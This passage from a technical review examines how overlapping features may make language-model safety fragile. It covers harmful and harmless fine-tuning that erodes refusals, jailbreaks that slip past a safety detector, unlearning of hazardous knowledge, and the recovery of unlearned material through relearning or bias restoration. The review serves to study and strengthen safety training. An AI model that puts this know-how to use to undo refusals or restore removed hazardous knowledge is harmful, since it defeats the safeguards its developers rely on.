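where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. The result is 0 if the two subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so a dedicated safety subspace should make their updates overlap strongly. But this pair never had the largest overlap in any layer of any model. Updates from maths and harmful training overlapped more. The findings also held for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

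The results for activations were similar. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from maths prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues infer that safety is not linearly separable in language models, but this overlap measure is not enough to show that. If harmful and harmless prompts each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, yet the remaining direction could still separate them perfectly. Wei and colleagues found that simple probes could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy in more than half of Llama 2's attention heads.

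The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wei and colleagues, unlike Ponkshe and colleagues, removed the part shared with other behaviour before looking for a safety region. When Wei and colleagues skipped that step, they also damaged the model's other behaviour. In both studies, protecting or filtering one part of the weights either failed to preserve safety or had a drawback.

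### Shared weights without overlapping features

Shared weights do not imply overlapping features. Take two features in two dimensions, with directions $v_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. They are at right angles, so there is no superposition. A layer that passes on the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 1 has the weights

$$W = 3\,v_1 v_1^\top + v_2 v_2^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

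Both features depend on all four weights. Setting the top-right weight to zero lowers the first feature's strength from 3 to 2.5 and raises the second's from 1 to 1.5. An experimenter who damaged this weight would see both behaviours change and might wrongly conclude that their features overlapped. Sharing a subspace does not show that features overlap either, because one subspace can contain many features at right angles to one another.

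The side effects of changing activations are slightly more direct evidence on this question. The benchmark *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that pushing activations along a refusal direction also changed other behaviours, especially social ones. It suggests superposition as the simplest explanation that fits, but explicitly does not present it as established. Shared meaning is again a possible alternative explanation.

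### How harmless training could drift towards safety

Harmless training often damages safety, which is puzzling if safety depends on a small subspace, because a random update to billions of weights would almost entirely miss it. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose that training can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them.

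A two-weight example shows how. Let $a$ be a weight that helps with maths and $s$ a weight on which refusals depend, and measure both as changes from their starting values. Suppose that fine-tuning minimizes

$$L = -a - c\,a\,s$$

The slope with respect to $s$ is $-ca$, which is zero at the start, so training initially changes only $a$. After a short time $t$, $a$ has grown to about $t$. The slope with respect to $s$ is then about $-ct$, and $s$ has grown to about $ct^2/2$. If a change in $s$ damages safety by $\lambda s^2/2$, the damage is

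$$\frac{\lambda c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time makes the damage 16 times as large. A developer who checked only the first step would see no threat to safety.

Springer and colleagues proved a general version of this fourth-power law for early training. Their proof assumes that safety depends on a few highly sensitive directions, that the first update is nearly at right angles to them, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning objective bends later updates towards them. The damage they call inevitable follows only when all three conditions hold. They did not measure how much the curvature bends updates in a real model because the calculation requires too much computation.

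They measured sensitivity using the Fisher information matrix $F$, which describes how much a small change in the weights alters the model's output probabilities. For safe answers, a few directions accounted for most of this sensitivity. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and scored each weight change $\Delta\theta$ by an approximation of $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, which is large when the change lies along sensitive directions. The next table shows harmfulness scores on a scale of 1 to 5 after full fine-tuning on five of the datasets.

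| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 ordinary instructions, selected for gradients like those of harmful data | 3.68 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 |
| Harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 |

The score was higher for bad advice and harmful examples than for most harmless data. But it failed to flag the selected instructions, which were nearly as damaging as bad advice, and it was not clearly related to harmfulness after LoRA. It is also calculated only from the total weight change, which would be the same whether the weights moved straight into the sensitive directions or curved towards them during training. The experiments therefore support the idea that safety depends on a few sensitive directions, but they do not test the explanation of how training reaches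 them.

### When compliance outweighs refusal

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue instead that a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training mainly teaches the last layers to turn this recognition into a refusal. On their account, harmless fine-tuning disrupts that last step but leaves the recognition intact.

After training on about 10,000 safety examples, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B complied with none of the harmful test requests. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised compliance to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen. Choosing instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety did not prevent the increase. One selection method reduced compliance from 83.0% to 54.2% in a Llama model with less safety training, but another was associated with a rise from 63.4% to 70.6% in the model trained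 on 10,000 safety examples.

Guo and colleagues decoded the activations at each layer as though they were the model's final output. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score for compliant words rose earlier and ended up higher. This could happen without any superposition. Suppose refusal has its own dimension, and the model refuses whenever the refusal score exceeds the compliance score. For some harmful request, the refusal score is 3 and the compliance score is 2. If training on 100 compliant answers raises the compliance score to 4, the model will comply even though the refusal feature hasn't changed.

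Refusals were also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought compliance back to zero after training on 100 instructions, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a refusal phrase reduced Llama's compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. The model must therefore have kept much of what it needs to refuse, which fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

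Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The sensitivity of refusals to weights in Llama's last layer rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a model trained on them. Guo and colleagues interpret this increase as the source of the fragility. But they estimated sensitivity from squared gradients of the probability of refusing, which are tiny when a model is almost certain to refuse and grow as it becomes less certain. The loss of refusals could therefore have caused the increase.

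Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores. Very little computation follows that layer, so copying its activations was almost certain to restore the output.

The damage sometimes extended beyond safety. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%, fell from 63.1% to 47.2% after the same 100 instructions. Qwen's score fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, so its results are better evidence that refusals are unusually fragile. LoRA reduced the damage, but Llama still complied with 11.0% of harmful requests after 100 instructions and 31.2% after 5,000.

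### What safety and preference training change

Jain and colleagues' experiments with an artificial language also show why a small safety mechanism might be easy to bypass. Safety training changes a layer's weights by some matrix $\Delta W$, which they decomposed as

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

For an input $a$, each term adds a vector along $u_i$ whose size is proportional to $\sigma_i (v_i \cdot a)$. Jain and colleagues found that this product was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. They also found that the output directions $u_i$ lay largely outside those the layer had used before, so safety training had in effect added a small detector for unsafe inputs that wrote mostly to a separate part of the activations.

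Supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning all produced this pattern, but DPO and unlearning separated safe from unsafe inputs more strongly. Successful jailbreaks hardly triggered the detector. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by more than 1 made models with supervised safety training more resistant to jailbreaks without harming their performance on safe inputs. A mechanism like this can fail even if it is separate from the rest of the network, because an input only has to avoid a few directions to bypass it.

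Later studies of other abilities also suggest that post-training often builds on what a model already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning strengthened an existing circuit for tracking entities, and work in which DPO bypassed an ability from pretraining without removing it. Later training may therefore only need to undo the bypass to restore such an ability.

Preference-training methods differ in their internal effects, however. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained probes to identify which of two answers people preferred. KTO and GRPO made preferred answers easier to distinguish. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method in RLHF, and SimPO, a relative of DPO, made little difference. DPO and ORPO made preferred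 answers harder to distinguish in Llama and Qwen.

Sinha and colleagues compared features before and after training using crosscoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn one set of features for two models at once. They associate DPO with rotated feature directions and ORPO with weaker activation of relevant features. The ORPO result is weak evidence about normal preference training because ORPO badly damaged Llama, whose average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12.

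Rotating features could change how much they interfere, but Sinha and colleagues did not measure that or test whether the trained behaviour survived further fine-tuning. Their training data concerned the general quality of answers, and the models had already been instruction-tuned. The study shows that conclusions about DPO may not carry over to RLHF with PPO, but not which method makes safety more durable.

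### Do less mixed features resist erosion?

If mixed features make safety fragile, separating them should help. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models are more robust when their features are monosemantic, with each neuron responding to one kind of thing. Their toy network represented 40 features in 20 dimensions. It classified clean data better with superposition, because it retained more features, but did better without it when the inputs were noisy or 90% of the training labels were wrong.

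Image classifiers gave similar results. On a set of photographs in 100 classes, a classifier trained with 90% of its labels wrong reached 34.4% accuracy using ordinary features, 45.9% using SAE features and 48.1% using features from a training method that encourages monosemantic neurons. With correct labels, all three scored between 66% and 67%. These tests measured how well a model learns from noisy data, not whether it keeps a learned behaviour during later training.

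For language models, Zhang and colleagues designed MonoLoRA, a version of LoRA with ReLUs before, between and after its two added matrices. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat to classify film reviews and, separately, to follow ordinary instructions. Two other models then scored its answers to harmful prompts, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

| Training | Safety score, first judge | Safety score, second judge | Task performance |
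|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.83 | 20.90 | 88.65 (reviews), 10.21 (instructions) |
| Reviews, LoRA | 7.90 | 20.60 | 92.78 |
| Reviews, MonoLoRA | 3.53 | 20.00 | 94.84 |
| Instructions, LoRA | 6.12 | 23.80 | 14.08 |
| Instructions, MonoLoRA | 6.04 | 22.60 | 14.48 |

MonoLoRA's clearest benefit is on film reviews, but only according to the first judge. The second judge did not find that ordinary LoRA had harmed safety there. On instructions, MonoLoRA prevented almost none of the damage according to the first judge and about two fifths of it according to the second.

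It is also unclear whether less mixed features caused these gains. Zhang and colleagues found that between 37% and 46% of the values inside the added modules were zero, but they did not measure whether the model's neurons became more monosemantic or its features overlapped less. Even more monosemantic neurons would not show that superposition had decreased, because polysemanticity can arise without superposition, as Bereska and colleagues also note. The ReLUs may instead have produced the gains by making the update smaller or confining it to fewer inputs. Comparing MonoLoRA with an ordinary LoRA update of the same size would help separate these explanations.

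## Does overlap make knowledge harder to remove without damage?

Unlearning should remove one body of knowledge and leave the rest alone. If that knowledge overlaps with other knowledge inside the network, removing it is likely to damage the other knowledge too. Wybitul and colleagues tested this in language models by varying how entangled biology was with other subjects, while keeping the training text and the unlearning methods the same. The evidence is controlled, but it bears only indirectly on superposition because entanglement covers sharing of any kind.

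### Selective gradient masking

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models of 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia (about 3.7 billion tokens). Biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens, were the forget set. Articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment formed a separate group of adjacent topics, and all other articles were the retain set.

To vary the entanglement, they used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* as a way to store a subject in parameters that a developer can later delete. In every layer, the method reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. An ordinary training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts the text, and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to reduce the error. Masking alters these passes according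 to the article:

1. On a biology article, the model predicts the text as usual, but only the reserved parameters change afterwards.
2. On a random tenth of the other articles, the method sets the reserved parameters to zero before the model predicts the text, so the rest of the network learns to do without them.
3. On the remaining articles, training proceeds as usual and can change every parameter.

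Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters after training, whereas Wybitul and colleagues kept them because they wanted models that retained knowledge of biology but stored it with different degrees of separation. They trained six models, applying masking for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training steps.

To check that this worked, they compared passages from each pair of subject groups. They averaged the final-layer activations over each passage and scaled the result to length one, so that each passage became a point. Three measures then compared the two clouds of points. The variance entanglement score divides the spread within the clouds by the separation of their centres:

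$$E = \frac{S_F + S_R}{\lVert \mu_F - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_R - \mu \rVert^2}$$

Here $S_F$ and $S_R$ are the average squared distances of the forget and retain points from their own centres, $\mu_F$ and $\mu_R$, and $\mu$ is the centre of all the points. The maximum mean discrepancy compares the two distributions after a non-linear transformation. The sliced Wasserstein distance estimates how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other.

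Biology moved away from the other subjects on all three measures as masking increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the suite is roughly a comparison of three more entangled models with three less entangled ones. The retain set and the adjacent topics also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

### The cost of unlearning biology

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model:

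- Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the prediction error on biology text, especially on tokens that the model predicts confidently, while training on the retain set to keep the error there low.
- Weight divergence regularization (WDR) trains only on the retain set and rewards the model for moving its weights away from their starting values.
- RMU, as described earlier, steers the activations on biology text towards random directions.

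Weak unlearning does little damage of any kind, so the models have to be compared at the same level of forgetting. Wybitul and colleagues compared them when the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the probability a model gives to each correct token has typically fallen by about a third. The table compares the damage in the most entangled model, which had no masking, with that in the least entangled ones.

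| Method | Damage to the retain set | Damage to adjacent topics |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Slightly more, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear difference |

The adjacent topics are a harder test because they are closest to biology and none of the methods trains the model to retain them. RMU did little damage overall, about a hundredth of what WDR did to the retain set, so any difference on adjacent topics may have been too small to detect.

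The one exception to the trend was the model with 20% masking under RMU. It did about as well as the less entangled models, although all three measures placed it in the more entangled group. The experiment had only one model at each level of masking, so it can't show whether this is a real exception or ordinary variation between training runs.

### Separate parameters or separate features?

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may change more than a model's entanglement. The most obvious candidate is where the model stores biology. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with parameters reserved for Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that gradients from Spanish text fell mainly on the reserved parameters even when masking was off. If biology text does the same in the Wikipedia models, most of WGA's changes should also fall on the reserved parameters, because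 WGA uses the same gradients with the sign reversed. The rest of the network was also trained to work without those parameters. WGA could therefore do less damage even if feature directions overlapped as much as before. The effect was weakest under WDR, the only method that doesn't use biology text, as we would expect if the location of the gradients matters.

Wybitul and colleagues define entanglement to include shared parameters, so this possibility does not undermine their conclusion. But it makes the experiment weak evidence about superposition, which concerns the angles between features.

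Their measures can't answer this question because they compare averages over whole passages. If training added the same vector to the activations of every biology passage, the two sets of activations would move apart and $E$ would fall, but the cosine between any two existing feature directions would stay the same. The measures also describe only the final layer, while RMU changed weights near the middle of the network.

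Masking throughout training also slightly reduces general performance, though this is a smaller concern. Shilov and colleagues estimated the loss as equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. Wybitul and colleagues accounted for the models' different starting points by measuring damage relative to each model's error before unlearning. They did not test whether the less entangled models were slower to relearn biology.

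### Damage close to the forget set

If overlap causes the damage, the examples most like the deleted ones should suffer most. Dolgova and Stich (2026) proved a result of this kind for a linear model in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*. The model predicts $x \cdot \theta$ for an example $x$, where $\theta$ is its list of weights. Gradient ascent on a deleted example $x_f$ with error $r$ changes the weights by $2\eta r\, x_f$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The prediction for any other example $x_q$ then changes by

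$$2\eta r\,(x_q \cdot x_f)$$

The expected extra squared error on $x_q$, compared with a model retrained without $x_f$, is roughly proportional to $(x_q \cdot x_f)^2$, so doubling the overlap roughly quadruples the extra error.

They found the same pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, they used gradient ascent to remove half of the training images of couches from a network that sorts photographs into 100 classes. The network still classified 98.6% of all the remaining training images correctly, compared with 99.9% for a retrained network. But it classified only 66.6% of the remaining couch images correctly, compared with 99.7% for the retrained network, a drop that barely showed in the overall average.

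The overlap here is between examples rather than features. Two photographs of couches have similar activations because both show couches, and their activations would be similar even in a network with unlimited dimensions.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, likewise report results separately for retained examples close to the forget set and those far from it. They also found that repairing the close examples undid some of the forgetting. Accuracy on the forget set steadily rose even though they held its average error constant, because the network got the forget examples most like the repaired ones right again while making larger errors on the rest. Their method is therefore designed to preserve the distribution of errors on the forget set as well as the average.

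Studies of language models often vary the similarity of the texts rather than the structure of the model. For example, *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) creates a high-entanglement test by taking the retain set from the same field as the hazardous material. In biology, the two sets have a word overlap of 20.8%. Similar texts probably have similar activations, but changing the texts also changes what the model is asked to keep.

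Whether entanglement makes knowledge harder or easier to remove can also depend on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) reports that the correlation between a prompt's entanglement and how much a model still recalls is positive under one method and negative under another.

### Facts learned in the same passage

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) found in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* that the text a model learns a fact from affects how cleanly the model can forget that fact. They fine-tuned language models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, so they knew exactly which texts the models had learned each fact from. Each text described one person and combined facts about their family, birthplace and work. They then tried to remove 100 of the facts and keep the others.

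Their score is 0.5 when the model loses the unwanted and wanted facts at the same rate, and 1 when it loses only the unwanted ones. The first column of results below gives the scores for gradient ascent on facts chosen at random. For the second, Wu and colleagues removed everything about 12 people, so that no passage mixed unwanted facts with wanted ones. For the third, they again used facts chosen at random but rewrote each passage as separate sentences, one for each fact.

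| Model | Combined facts, random removal | Combined facts, whole people removed | Separate sentences, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

With combined facts and random removal, unlearning was not selective at all. Both changes helped, though the scores remained far from 1. The first and third columns used the same models, the same facts and the same facts to be removed, and differed only in the wording of the training text. Since the models had the same number of dimensions for the same facts, a shortage of dimensions can't by itself explain the difference in scores.

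Wu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to entangled representations, but they did not measure the models' activations. They also studied only facts learned during fine-tuning, which a model may store differently from those it learned in pretraining.

### Removing what facts have in common

Sondej and Yang (2025) argue in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that most unlearning methods cause damage because they change representations that many facts share. When they calculated the update that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France, its effect on the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain was 84% as strong.

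This follows from how training changes a weight matrix. For a single token, the update is the product of the activations entering the matrix, $a$, and the gradient at its output, $g$. The similarity between the updates for two facts is therefore

$$\cos(a_1, a_2)\,\cos(g_1, g_2)$$

Sentences about the capitals of France and Spain produce similar activations and gradients, so their updates are similar too. This similarity depended heavily on wording. The update affected the same fact about Paris by 54% in German, 16% in Russian and 4% in Portuguese.

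CIR removes the common part before it changes any weights:

1. It collects the activations and gradients that the forget set produces in each MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.
2. It finds their mean and the directions in which they vary most, on the assumption that anything common to many texts is not specific to the fact.
3. It subtracts these components, 24 for the activations and 36 for the gradients, and calculates the update from what remains.

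Sondej and Yang tested CIR, a step that removes shared components, on hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B. They stopped each run when the prediction error on general text had risen by a set amount. With a limit of 0.1%, two standard methods lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions by at most one percentage point. On cybersecurity questions, with a limit of 0.5%, adding CIR to one of those methods lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 43.7%, even after an attempt at relearning. The unlearning objective and the layers were the same in this comparison, so it is good evidence that removing shared components makes unlearning more selective.

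Sondej and Yang's result is weaker evidence about superposition. They invoke superposition to explain why removing whole directions worked better than switching off individual entries of the activations. But removing directions would also work better if features were spread over many neurons and still at right angles to one another. The facts about Paris and Madrid share mostly their wording and the idea of a capital city.

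CIR is also better suited to removing facts than behaviour. Sondej and Yang note that a tendency such as deceptiveness may rely on representations that are common across training texts, which CIR would class as irrelevant and leave unchanged.

### Pushing forget and retain features apart

Tang and Khanna (2026) change the representations instead of filtering the update. Their method, CLReg, from *From Logits to Latents*, adds a term to an existing unlearning objective. The term pulls the activations of a forget example towards those of a paraphrase and pushes them away from those of retained examples.

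They added it to five unlearning methods. In tests on invented authors, general performance improved with all five methods in both sizes of Llama they tried. With one method, SimNPO, the 8B model's entanglement score $E$ fell from 20.24 to 5.90, and a combined measure of general performance rose from 0.673 to 0.698.

On news articles, CLReg again greatly reduced SimNPO's entanglement score, from 92.18 to 11.09, but this time the score for retained knowledge fell, from 0.478 to 0.424. The model had also forgotten much more of the target material, so the two retention scores don't compare damage at the same level of forgetting. Still, the result shows that separating the two groups of texts doesn't guarantee less damage.

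The fall in $E$ is expected, since the added term trains the model to separate the two groups. As in Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, the result describes whole texts and gives little information about the angles between individual features.

### Repeated knowledge editing

Knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it, raises the same problem. Methods such as ROME can change one fact with little damage, but after dozens or hundreds of edits the model often becomes unusable. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to superposition.

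ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a store that turns a key $k$, the activations for a subject such as a person's name, into a value $Wk$, the information about that subject. To give the key $k_e$ a new value $v_e$, it makes the smallest change that fits, after allowing for how often different keys occur. Hu and colleagues worked out how this affects the value of another key, $k_j$:

$$\Delta v_j = p\,(v_e - W k_e), \qquad p = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

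The matrix $C$ records how keys vary and occur together in ordinary text. The edit doesn't change the other fact if $p$ is zero, but moves its value by 95% of the intended change if $p$ is 0.95. The effects of successive edits add up.

The formula is exact for a single matrix and shows that overlapping keys are enough to cause damage. The evidence that superposition produces the overlap in real models is much weaker. Hu and colleagues calculated $p$ for every pair among 128 facts in 11 language models. Most values were close to zero, but a few were large. The relevant layer in each model has thousands of dimensions, more than enough to hold 128 keys at right angles, so the overlaps don't show that the models had run out of dimensions.

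Shared name endings explain the largest overlaps more simply. In the first layer of the model GPT-J, seven pairs of facts had a $p$ of 1.00, and the next highest value was 0.13. The names in all seven pairs end alike, as in Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, or Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues took each key from the subject's last token. GPT-J's first MLP processes that token before attention has added any information about the words before it, so two subjects with the same last token have the same key.

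This also complicates the finding that larger models have less superposition, which Hu and colleagues inferred from kurtosis. Kurtosis is high when most values are close to zero and a few are far from it. Unrelated directions tend to overlap less in a larger space, so kurtosis can rise simply because most values shrink while the values for pairs with the same last token stay near 1.

Hu and colleagues also state that interference grows in proportion to the number of edits. But the values of $p$ averaged about zero, so many of the effects could cancel. If 1,000 edits each had a $p$ of 0.01 and changed values in the same direction, the total interference would be 10 times the size of one edit. With random signs, it would typically be about 0.3 times the size of one edit. Repeated edits with ROME did gradually make GPT-J forget unrelated facts, but Hu and colleagues did not vary the overlap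 between keys or check whether the facts with the largest $p$ were forgotten first.

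## Why can unlearned material come back?

Material that unlearning should have removed often returns after brief fine-tuning, even when the unlearning did little damage elsewhere. Superposition is one possible explanation, because a feature that shares its direction with others is hard to remove without harming them, so training may only hide it. The controlled evidence for this explanation comes from toy networks. There is good evidence that unlearned material returns in language models, but much less evidence about why.

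### Relearning in language models

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured how much unlearned material comes back. They made Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, unlearn a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code, then briefly fine-tuned it on the same amount of text. The table shows the results after 100 successive removal requests, with gradient ascent as the unlearning method and the forget set (the text to be unlearned) as the relearning data. At a higher learning rate, each training step changes the weights more.

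| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy, unlearned | Forget-set accuracy, relearned | Retain-set accuracy, unlearned | Retain-set accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning makes accuracy collapse on the retain set as well as the forget set. Forgetting was catastrophic in all three cases but irreversible only at the highest learning rate. Developers want irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic, but none of the main experiments achieved it.

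Fine-tuning on the forget set can also teach the material again. Some relearned models reached 83.8% on the forget set, above the original model's 78.9%. An extra round of training on the test material is a simpler explanation than Xu and colleagues' suggestion that unlearning reorganized the model's representations in a useful way.

Relearning from other text avoids this problem. In another experiment, gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the forget set to zero. The next table shows how far accuracy recovered with different kinds and amounts of text.

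| Relearning text, as a share of the forget set's size | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text cannot teach a model the removed documents, so the recovery to 65.7% must have drawn on something that survived unlearning. That may have been a general ability to predict text, which gradient ascent had also disrupted, rather than a memory of those documents. A model that had never seen the forget set would be a useful comparison, but training one of this size is expensive.

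Recovery in this experiment also required changes to the weights. Paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak, five examples from the forget set and storing the weights at lower precision all left accuracy at or below 0.03%. A prompt was unlikely to retrieve specific material from a model this badly damaged.

Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. It lowered forget-set accuracy to 27.8%, and relearning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. The method still did considerable damage, lowering retain-set accuracy from 65.5% to 51.4%. They call this forgetting only "seemingly irreversible" because they did not try relearning on the forget set. Someone who had even a few of the removed documents might recover much more of the material.

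They also looked for signs of reversibility inside the models by measuring how far the average activations had moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model. In Yi-6B, large movements predicted poor recovery. But the measure does not work well for comparing unlearning methods. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.56, and relearning raised accuracy from zero to 77.2%. Negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model against the answers in the forget set, moved them by only 1.26 in one run, but relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%. The measure also averages over whole texts, as Wybitul and colleagues' entanglement measures do, so it gives little information about overlapping features.

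### A feature hidden behind a threshold

Samanta and colleagues studied recovery in a toy network, where they knew every feature's direction. The network compresses 16 features into 4 dimensions and then rebuilds them. Each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs. After the network had finished ordinary training, they trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, while still reporting the other 15, including one called A.

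One way to remove B is to edit the activations with a matrix $P$ that deletes B and leaves A unchanged. Let $u$ and $v$ be the directions of A and B, each of length one, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between them. The direction of A can be split into a part along $v$ and a part along some direction $s$ at right angles to it:

$$u = \rho\, v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

Applying $P$ to both sides, with $Pu = u$ and $Pv = 0$, gives

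$$Ps = \frac{u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The edit therefore has to amplify anything along $s$, including noise and other features' contributions, by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. This minimum is about 1.15 when $\rho = 0.5$ and 3.2 when $\rho = 0.95$. If A and B lie on the same line, no such edit exists.

At a cosine of 0.1, the factor is only 1.005, so a slight overlap between two features is hardly an obstacle. The difficulty comes from having to preserve many features. The other 15 features in this network span all four dimensions, so a matrix that leaves them all unchanged must also leave B unchanged.

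Training can avoid the problem by suppressing B's output instead of removing B from the activations. The network reports B as

$$\hat{x}_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_B \cdot h + b_B)$$

where $r_B$ is the direction it reads and $b_B$ is a bias. Samanta and colleagues first fixed the weights that write features into $h$, so that suppression could change only the readout. They did this in 100 networks in which A and B pointed in opposite directions.

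The AUROC measures detection as the chance that a randomly chosen input with B scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. After suppression, the AUROC was 0.505. Restoring only the bias to its value before suppression raised the AUROC to 0.815. In a similar set of 30 networks, it had been 0.853 before suppression, so the change in the bias, a single number, accounted for most of the loss.

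Suppose, for illustration, that B adds 0.3 to the score, A subtracts 0.3, and suppression has lowered the bias to −0.5. The score is then −0.2 for an input with only B, −0.5 for an empty input and −0.8 for an input with only A. The ReLU sets all three to zero. With the bias back at −0.1, the scores are 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, so only the input with B gives a nonzero output.

Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with the absolute value of the score. In the example, the output is then 0.2 for B, 0.5 for the empty input and 0.8 for A. The output for B has risen, but it is now lower than the output for either input without B. The same happened in the trained networks, where the AUROC fell to 0.159 and the average output for an empty input was 0.77. An experimenter who tested only inputs containing B would wrongly conclude that the network could detect B again.

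Reversing the ranking would have raised that low AUROC to 0.841. Nearly all the suppressed scores were negative, so taking the absolute value reversed their order. The score that the threshold is applied to had therefore kept almost all of its information about B.

This recovery does not depend on A and B sharing a direction. When they started at right angles, restoring the bias still raised the AUROC to 0.811. B still overlapped with some other features, but a low bias could just as well suppress the output of a feature that had its own dimension. The experiment is good evidence that a usable signal can remain when the output is silent, but it does not show that superposition is responsible.

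Recovery was also less complete in other networks. Adding a second layer, which could change during suppression, reduced the AUROC after bias restoration to 0.538. In a network with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007 but left the AUROC at 0.851 before any repair, so the network could still distinguish inputs with B from those without it.

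### Why the hidden signal fades

When Samanta and colleagues also let the writing weights change during suppression, at the same learning rate as the rest of the network, the length of B's contribution to the activations fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped.

To find the cause, they took 30 suppressed networks with B's contribution intact and trained them further in three ways. They then used two probes to detect B from the activations, a linear one and one that used decision trees, which can pick up non-linear patterns.

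| Further training | Length of B's contribution | Linear probe (AUROC) | Tree probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B in some inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B never present | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training the other outputs was enough to weaken B, even though this training did not penalize B's own output. In this network, B occurs independently of the other features, so its contribution can't help to predict them and only disturbs their readouts. If $e_B$ is B's contribution to the activations and the rest of the network stays fixed, the error on the other outputs is

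$$L = L_0 + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, e_B^\top H e_B$$

where $L_0$ is the error without this disturbance, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B's strength, $n$ is the number of outputs, and $H$ describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training can reduce this error by shrinking $e_B$.

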